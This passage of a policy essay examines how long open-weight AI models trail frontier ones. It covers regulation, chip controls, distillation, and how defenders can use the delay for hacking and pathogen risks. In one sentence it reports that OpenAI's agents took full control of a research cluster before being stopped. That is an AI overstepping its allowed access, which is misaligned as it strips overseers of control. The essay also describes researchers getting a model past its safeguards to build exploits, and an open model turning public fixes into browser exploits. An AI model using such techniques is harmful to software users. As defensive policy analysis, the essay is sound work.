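| US federal rules | No general safety duties, but limits on the chips they can buy or rent | No general safety duties |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Cover only models above the compute threshold, with most duties limited to companies with large revenues | The same |

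None of the American laws in the table stops a Chinese developer from publishing weights that Americans can download.

### What the EU can do to a foreign developer

The AI Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes posting the weights on a public download site. A foreign developer normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, but developers of free, open models don't have to unless the model has "systemic risk". A model as efficient as DeepSeek-V3 would probably fall into that category only if the Commission designated it.

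Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model and order the developer to withdraw it. Alibaba and Xiaomi sell many other products in Europe, so they would have a strong reason to comply. Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek probably have much less to lose there.

A case under a different law suggests how such a dispute might go. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's model weights.

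The Commission also has a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. The first companies to sign it, in August 2025, included Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but no Chinese developers. It's unclear whether any Chinese developer has signed since, or how Chinese developers have answered any requests from the Commission.

The Commission could order Z.AI to remove GLM-5.3 from download sites, but Z.AI couldn't delete the copies people already have, and the model's licence lets them pass those copies on. The two House committees point out that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The Commission might therefore struggle to find out which European products contain the model.

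A developer could also try to avoid the Act with a licence that forbids use of its model in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market anyway becomes responsible for the model. This gives the Commission some control over legitimate businesses, but criminals will ignore both the licence and the guidelines.

### China's own rules and promises

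China regulates AI quite strictly. But Graham Webster of Stanford notes, in The Next Web's account, that its rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to control what it produces, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. These rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so a developer can publish weights for foreigners without being subject to the rules.

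Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises. In May 2024 Z.AI, then called Zhipu, signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, as did Mistral. Signatories were supposed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Z.AI still hadn't published one when it released GLM-5.2 sixteen months after that deadline. Its two-week delay of GLM-5.3 for safety work is a better sign, but voluntary promises aren't much to rely on when a company can break one for over a year without a penalty.

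The Chinese government may limit foreign access to China's top AI models. In July 2026 The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* reported that the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month discussing such limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Two people familiar with the talks said the limits could cover open models as well as closed ones, but might apply only to future models.

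A Chinese ban on publishing model weights could delay open-weight models more than anything Washington has tried, because most of the best ones are Chinese. The ban would have to cover publication within China too, since anyone there who downloaded the weights could send them abroad. The leading open model would then come from a developer outside China and would probably be further behind the frontier.

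But the officials had made no decision in July, and Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 the following month. The officials also seem to have been at least as interested in protecting Chinese technology as in preventing misuse. At a conference in Shanghai that July, President Xi Jinping urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI, and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

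### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which should lengthen the lag by leaving Chinese developers with less computing power.

Despite US export controls, China still buys large numbers of advanced chips legally and gets others from smugglers, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims on social media, based on his own research, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China.

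Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or a parent company in China. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, and it can apply to chips that are already installed. Data centres have to check who owns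 their customers.

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on closely related hardware to train DeepSeek-V3. With 750 chips, that would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. If better methods cut the computing needed tenfold in a year, the same result would take about two weeks a year later. So the rule leaves enough rented computing to reproduce an older model, but it should hold back much larger training runs more.

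We can make a rough estimate of what the rule might add to the lag. Suppose it works perfectly, China loses a quarter of its computing, and every Chinese developer's training budget shrinks by the same proportion. The leader's advantage in computing then grows by a factor of 4/3. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of *g* each year, the extra lag is

log(4/3) / log *g* years

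This is about six weeks if *g* is 10 and three months if *g* is 3. The true figure could be smaller, because developers could move chips from serving customers to training, or larger, because developers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

In 2026, almost four years after the chip export controls began, open models trailed the leading models by about six months, but nobody knows how far behind they would have been without the controls. Chinese companies go to a lot of trouble to rent and smuggle chips, which suggests that the shortage holds them back.

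Congress may tighten the controls again. In November the chairmen of three House committees asked for the annual defence act to include four bills on chips and remote access, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*.

### Distillation, foreign accounts and theft

American developers have tried to stop Chinese competitors from training on their models' outputs. In March 2026 Anthropic added code to its programming tool, Claude Code, to detect users who were in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that a developer found the code, Anthropic said it would remove it, and Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code.

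These efforts haven't worked well so far. Anthropic's accusations in February 2026 covered 16 million exchanges with Claude, but the company later attributed 151 million to Alibaba alone. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but the earlier countermeasures didn't end the practice.

Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic made it harder to extract a model's reasoning by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. It is too early to know whether this has slowed anyone down.

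There have also been few penalties. The House China committee wanted the Commerce Department to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members can't buy certain American goods without a licence. It also wanted the Justice Department to look at cases of distillation, according to The Edge Singapore. By mid-October the government had put no company on the list for distillation. Z.AI has been on it since January 2025 for other reasons, but it still released GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

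GLM-5.3 also helps show how much even a complete ban on distillation could achieve. Z.AI had no ordinary way to train on the outputs of the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, but its model roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in under five months. Z.AI may have got there faster by distilling other American models on general sale, so a developer acting alone can't protect a capability just by restricting its best model.

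If a follower stole the first model's weights, the lag would disappear. Better security can help prevent that, but it can't make the lag longer than the time a follower needs to build its own model. No theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, which is fairly reassuring. The Hugging Face incident is less so, because OpenAI's own agents took full control of one of its research clusters before anyone stopped them. Chinese officials have similar worries. They have discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law, according to one person familiar with the Ministry of Commerce's talks.

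### Hosts, cloud companies and government buyers

The November chip rule makes data centres check who is renting their chips, but not what those customers do with a finished model. Governments could require them to check that too. Many attackers would have to rent machines to run GLM-5.3, and the provider might notice an attack. The check would work less well each year as smaller models improve, and an attacker could look for a provider in a country without the rule.

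A government could also require sites that host model downloads to wait for a safety test before publishing a very capable model. Developers could still post the weights on a site in another country, but they would at least have to do so deliberately.

Bans on government use are easier to impose. In October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*. The administration is also considering whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. These measures might protect government data and reduce dependence on China, but they don't stop a hacker from using a model he has already downloaded, and no evidence shows that they slow the model's developer.

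Uren thinks the United States should instead develop its own good open-weight models, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. That would give American businesses a supplier subject to American courts. It would also give criminals another capable model to download, so the government would have to decide how to test it before its release.

### The export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

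The American government has used one much stronger power, but only against an American company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards and to show how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several could find the same flaws and that all of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

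If this is right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something they could already do with a Chinese one. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have had concerns it didn't publish. But the case shows how an export order on one company can leave the same ability available elsewhere.

The department lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and to share information about jailbreaks. The order may therefore have improved Anthropic's safeguards. The order's direct effect on the lag can't have been more than about 18 days, which is how long competitors were unable to learn from the two models.

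Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

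The White House has since set up a voluntary framework under which the government reviews certain closed models for hacking risk. It reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, although these have weaker safeguards and can't be withdrawn. Leaving them out makes some sense if the aim is to examine new capabilities first. But the government could still influence an American developer that followed the leaders and planned to publish its model's weights.

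### Do rules at home just hand the lead to others?

Many people oppose strict rules on American developers because Chinese ones wouldn't have to follow them. The argument goes like this:

1. Safety rules slow down the companies that have to obey them.
2. Companies in other countries carry on at full speed.
3. They eventually reach new capabilities first, and may take less care with them.
4. The country with the rules ends up with less influence and no more safety.

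President Trump seems to hold a version of this view. He was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The strength of this argument depends on how much a rule slows the leader. If the best foreign models are six months behind, an American developer that spends three extra months on testing will still be three months ahead, even if its competitors don't slow down. If it stops for a year, it will be six months behind. The argument is therefore strong against a long pause by one country and weak against the American state laws, which mostly require companies to publish documents and report accidents. Some Chinese companies may have unreleased models that are closer to the lead than their public ones, which would leave less room for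 delay.

The second premise is also doubtful, because followers learn from the leader. The two House committees, both with Republican chairmen, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, Chinese developers would have less to copy when American ones slowed down, and it is hard to believe that they would then race ahead.

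If the leading developer slowed down, its followers would probably slow down for a while too, but they probably wouldn't stop. DeepSeek developed important methods of its own, and Z.AI matched Mythos Preview without general access to it. The strongest followers would probably learn to make progress without a leader, though nobody has measured how long that would take.

The other reply is that some dangers threaten every country, so governments have reasons to agree on rules even while their companies compete. A criminal can use GLM-5.3 against a Chinese bank as easily as against an American one. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks China will have to accept that some models are going to be dangerous, according to The News International. The talks in Beijing about restricting foreign access suggest that some officials have started to accept this.

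### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

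On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The same day, Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that the US would oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI.

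Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Their dispute over chips continued, and The Straits Times expected them to meet again in Miami in December (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government has announced any limit on the release of open-weight models.

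The exchange on testing could still matter for followers. If both governments had their developers test for the same dangerous skills before publishing weights, a Chinese open model would get some of the scrutiny that American law can't impose on it. Such an agreement would be unusually easy to check, because either government could download the model and repeat the tests. But this check would come after release, so by the time it revealed careless testing, anyone else could have downloaded the model too.

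## What a few months of delay can buy

Chip rules, export orders and a company's own restraint can slow the spread of a capability, but none of them has stopped it. They delay open-weight models by a few months, and the value of that delay depends on what people need to do in that time.

A delay is useful if it lasts long enough for a particular remedy to take effect. Five months is plenty of time to update a web browser, but probably far too little to develop a vaccine against a previously unknown virus. Anyone who says a delay is long enough, or too short, therefore has to specify the harm and the remedy.

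### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner rejects the view that governments must indefinitely block the spread of dangerous models, though she accepts most of the argument for it. She agrees that AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that one attack could kill thousands or even millions.

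A policy can target the frontier, where governments have only a few enormous computing clusters to watch, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice shut down a power grid. Misuse depends on fixed capabilities, which keep getting cheaper to reproduce, so a lasting ban would have to cover smaller developers every year.

Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become both more intrusive and less effective.

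Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer, the period in which people know what criminals will soon be able to do. Governments could train the companies that run power and water systems, get the newest models' abilities into widely used security software, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She isn't an expert in security or biology and offers these only as a sketch.

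Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying open releases or by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier. Toner thought the forecast for models that help novices make known pathogens was already clear when she wrote, so she wanted preparation to start then. Acting on a forecast can give people much more time than the lag between the first model and those that follow.

She doesn't promise this will work. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse. People have long dealt with criminals who use new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

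### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort these preparations. Most AI policy is meant to change what models can do or who can use them. Adaptation means assuming that a capability will spread and trying to reduce the harm.

In one of their examples, a criminal uses a model to write emails that will fool particular employees of an arms manufacturer. The criminal wants to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state. The company can step in at three points:

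- **Avoid:** It makes the names and contact details of its staff harder to find, so the criminal has more trouble sending the emails at all.
- **Defend:** It trains staff to recognise such emails and requires a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files, so fewer emails lead to a theft.
- **Remedy:** It keeps some false documents on its servers, so the buyer can't rely on what the criminal stole.

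The company could probably hide its staff list within days, but training everyone would take longer. All of these measures work equally well whichever model wrote the email, including a small one that no law covers or one from a country that ignores the rules. That is a big advantage over measures that depend on identifying the dangerous model.

Bernardi and colleagues point out that adaptation usually takes planning, though they don't claim that any particular measure works well. For example, fewer pedestrians die on British roads than in the past partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people learned to be careful.

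### A simple model of exposure

Suppose that people's exposure to some harm halves every *H* months after the first warning. A follower that arrives after *L* months then meets this share of the original exposure:

2<sup>−*L*/*H*</sup>

This model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured *H* for any of these harms. Five months is a reasonable figure for *L*, because Epoch AI estimates the general lag of open models at four months on average, and AISI estimates the lag in hacking at four to seven months.

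A follower that arrives after five months faces a little under a third of the initial exposure if exposure halves every three months, and about 87% if it halves every two years. The table also shows the effect of delaying the follower by another three months.

| Exposure halves every | Left after 5 months | Left after 8 months | Gain from the extra 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.1% | Almost none | Almost nothing |
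| 3 months | 31.5% | 15.7% | About 16 points |
| 2 years | 86.6% | 79.4% | About 7 points |
| 10 years | 97.2% | 95.5% | About 2 points |

Extra delay helps most when people need a moderate amount of time to protect themselves. It adds little if they need only weeks, because they will have finished before the cheaper model arrives, or if they need ten years, because they will have barely started.

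The same formula gives a rough idea of what defenders have lost as open models have caught up. AISI earlier estimated the hacking lag at six to ten months. If exposure halves every three months, 16% remains after eight months, the middle of that range, and 28% remains after five and a half months, the middle of the newer range. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

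Real exposure doesn't fall so smoothly. Some people never install an update, for example. If they make up 20% of the total and everyone else's exposure halves every three months, 45% remains after five months instead of 31.5%.

Other remedies give no protection until they are finished. If a remedy takes six months and the follower arrives after five, everyone is exposed for only one month. If the remedy takes two years, the same five-month head start shortens the dangerous period from 24 months to 19. That gain is modest, but it might still be worth having if an attack could kill a great many people.

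### How long remedies take

The best figures come from software, where someone has to find a flaw, write a fix and publish it, and users then have to install it.

Models have made the first step much faster. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, according to Anthropic. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of the highly severe Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

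Claude Mythos Preview later found 271 more Firefox bugs. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla's Bobby Holley argues that this kind of search favours defenders in the long run. When a flaw takes a person months to find, defenders miss some, and an attacker needs only one. If machines can find every flaw cheaply, he says, defenders can remove them all first.

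The supply of undiscovered flaws hasn't run out yet, though. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work. It found another 81 highly severe flaws in Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

The later steps are slower. The software times in the next table come from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic. The last two rows are historical examples from medicine and law.

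| Remedy | Time it takes | Does it fit into five months? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a published fix to Firefox users | Median of 19 days | Yes |
| Updating Windows on centrally managed computers | 7 days to reach 90% of them, 11 until a forced restart | Yes |
| Fixing flaws in large organisations' software | Many weeks or months | Partly |
| Updating industrial and medical devices | Often has to wait for a fixed maintenance date | Often not |
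| A vaccine against a new virus | About 11 months for the first authorised Covid-19 vaccines | No |
| Fines under a new law | 24 months for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | No |

The figure for vaccines is too optimistic in one respect. Work on the Covid-19 vaccines could begin in earnest once scientists had published the virus's genome in January 2020. If researchers are warned only that a model can design pathogens, they won't know which pathogen to expect. So during the buffer they can only work on general protection, such as the universal flu vaccine and broad antiviral drugs that Toner suggests, or on factories that could produce a new vaccine quickly.

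DNA-synthesis screening could be expanded faster. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen, and a company that doesn't do this could presumably start within months. But a determined attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen, so exposure may fall very little until almost all of them do. Getting the last few to screen probably takes a law.

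New laws are slow. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the European Commission couldn't fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and its duties begin in January 2027. If cheaper models follow the first by five months, three rounds of them could arrive between the RAISE Act's passage and the start of its duties.

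Governments can act much faster with powers they already have, as the US Commerce Department did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic. A law passed after a warning will usually come too late to help before cheaper models catch up, but if it gives officials standing powers, they could use them when the next capability appears.

### When a fix helps the attacker

Installing fixes is the best example of a remedy that can be completed in a few months, but open models have now made it less reliable. Attackers can learn from a published fix before users receive it, during a period called the patch gap.

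Attackers also used to need much of that time. Criminals released the WannaCry worm in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw the worm used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws that already had a fix.

Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 published Firefox fixes. It produced its first working exploit in just under an hour, and eight within about 12 hours. They tested only the part of Firefox that runs a web page's code, without the rest of the browser's protections. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code for Windows, but the model still built eight complete exploits from 21 Windows fixes, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

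Those tests used a model that the public couldn't get. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3. For each version of Firefox, the model had only the information that was public when that version came out. The goal was to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

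GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No safeguards stopped it, although the researchers described the task as a security exercise.

The cost of roughly $1,000 per attack excludes the earlier development work. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of spending. Ament and colleagues don't find that very reassuring, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

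Delaying GLM-5.3 gave developers more time to fix old flaws before criminals had the model. But every new fix now starts another race, and judging by the experiment, attackers may need only a day or two. If Z.AI had published the model three months later, these races would have started three months later and otherwise been much the same.

Developers can get a more lasting benefit from the buffer by changing how they release fixes. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship, moving it from test versions to users faster, and not publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Mozilla had already gone from monthly to roughly weekly updates, but that wasn't enough, probably because updates were still too far apart. Even if every fix went into the next weekly update, it would wait three and a half days on average, longer than the 48 hours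 GLM-5.3 was allowed.

Xiao and colleagues think that writing software with fewer flaws is a more durable answer. Programming languages such as Rust prevent certain common memory errors, and some protections defeat a whole class of exploits. Rewriting the important parts of a large program this way would probably take far longer than five months, but developers would only have to do it once.

### Deny access or build resilience?

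Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the case for keeping dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They think rival great powers can agree on this, because terrorists threaten all of them. They compare AI chips to the uranium and chemical ingredients that governments already track, and propose three kinds of control:

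- Governments would keep track of advanced chips, for example by monitoring shipments and building location checks into the hardware.
- Developers would protect the weights of their best models from theft.
- AI companies would detect and refuse harmful requests, much as DNA companies screen their orders.

Protecting the weights seems the most useful of these, because theft makes *L* zero and leaves no buffer at all.

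Tracking chips is less useful against small groups, who can run a downloaded model on one expensive computer. Toner thinks export controls can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but can't stop a person from putting eight in a basement. Refusing harmful requests works only while people have to use the company's own service.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear system as a cartel, which works because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, competitors can learn to make them, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. Export controls therefore give a country a limited amount of time, and their value depends on how the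 country uses it.

They also argue that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually. This is probably right about national power but less convincing about misuse. Where a dangerous capability works like a fixed threshold, crossing it could matter almost as much as acquiring a bomb.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think controls on access can gain a few months at most, and that governments would have to keep adding restrictions to gain more. Licences for new models could lead to limits on open weights, and then on what researchers may publish. If a cheaper training method got around the controls, an unprepared society would have no other protection.

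Kapoor and Narayanan point out that earlier security tools spread without causing a disaster. Automated programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited most, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful, and recall that teenagers once brought down some of the largest shopping websites.

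The comparison is weaker for models like Mythos Preview, because the older tools mostly find flaws and leave the exploits to experts.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also needs many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, which the US government is bad at organising. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier. If governments are slow to coordinate, a five-month buffer may end before the money for hospitals and schools arrives.

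The two camps agree more than the titles of their pieces suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and Toner supports modest delays to open releases. They disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about whether anyone can keep a capability from terrorists for many years.

The evidence on lags favours the critics. If exposure halves every two years, a follower would have to arrive four years late for exposure to have fallen to a quarter, and no restriction so far has caused a delay close to that long. Biology may be an exception if open developers leave dangerous material out of their training data, since that could lengthen the lag considerably. For hacking, a few months of restriction are worthwhile if people use them to prepare.

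### Defenders who have to wait

Cheaper training also improves the leaders' models, so defenders could always have a better model than most attackers. Pilz and colleagues think this advantage might work as a defense, but only if the leading model is far enough ahead, which is more likely against individuals than against a hostile state. Defense also has to be feasible in the field in question, and governments may need to run experiments to find out whether it is.

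Defenses also depend on law and money. A defensive model might need permission to enter sensitive networks and act without waiting for a person to approve, and a model that looks for scams might have to read private messages. Companies may not build such tools unless a government pays for them.

GPT-6 Cyber's work on Firefox is a good example of the idea working, since the model found flaws and also proposed fixes. But OpenAI is initially offering it only to approved customers, and the companies most likely to get it probably already have good security teams.

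Many organisations with weak defences and little money would benefit more, such as the schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about. In a laboratory test by the security company Dragos, an OpenAI model given almost no instructions found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages a mock power plant's protective equipment. A real plant would need to know about such flaws early, because it may have to wait months for a chance to install a fix.

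Restrictions on what a model will discuss have a similar drawback. Bernardi and colleagues note that filtering out virology could hinder a terrorist, but it could also hinder students and scientists who work on diseases.

The exposure formula gives a rough sense of how much access matters. Suppose defenders with the leading model halve their exposure every three months, and those without it halve theirs every two years. The table shows the average exposure when the follower arrives.

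| Defenders with access | Follower arrives after | Average exposure left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 59% |
| 50% | 8 months | 48% |
| 90% | 5 months | 37% |

With these invented numbers, giving the model to most of the remaining defenders helps more than delaying the follower for another three months. The comparison assumes that every defender knows how to use the model, but a small hospital may need help. It also leaves out the added risk that someone with access misuses the model or that criminals steal an account. A company could reduce both problems by searching the hospital's software for flaws and sending it the fixes, so the hospital doesn't need an account.
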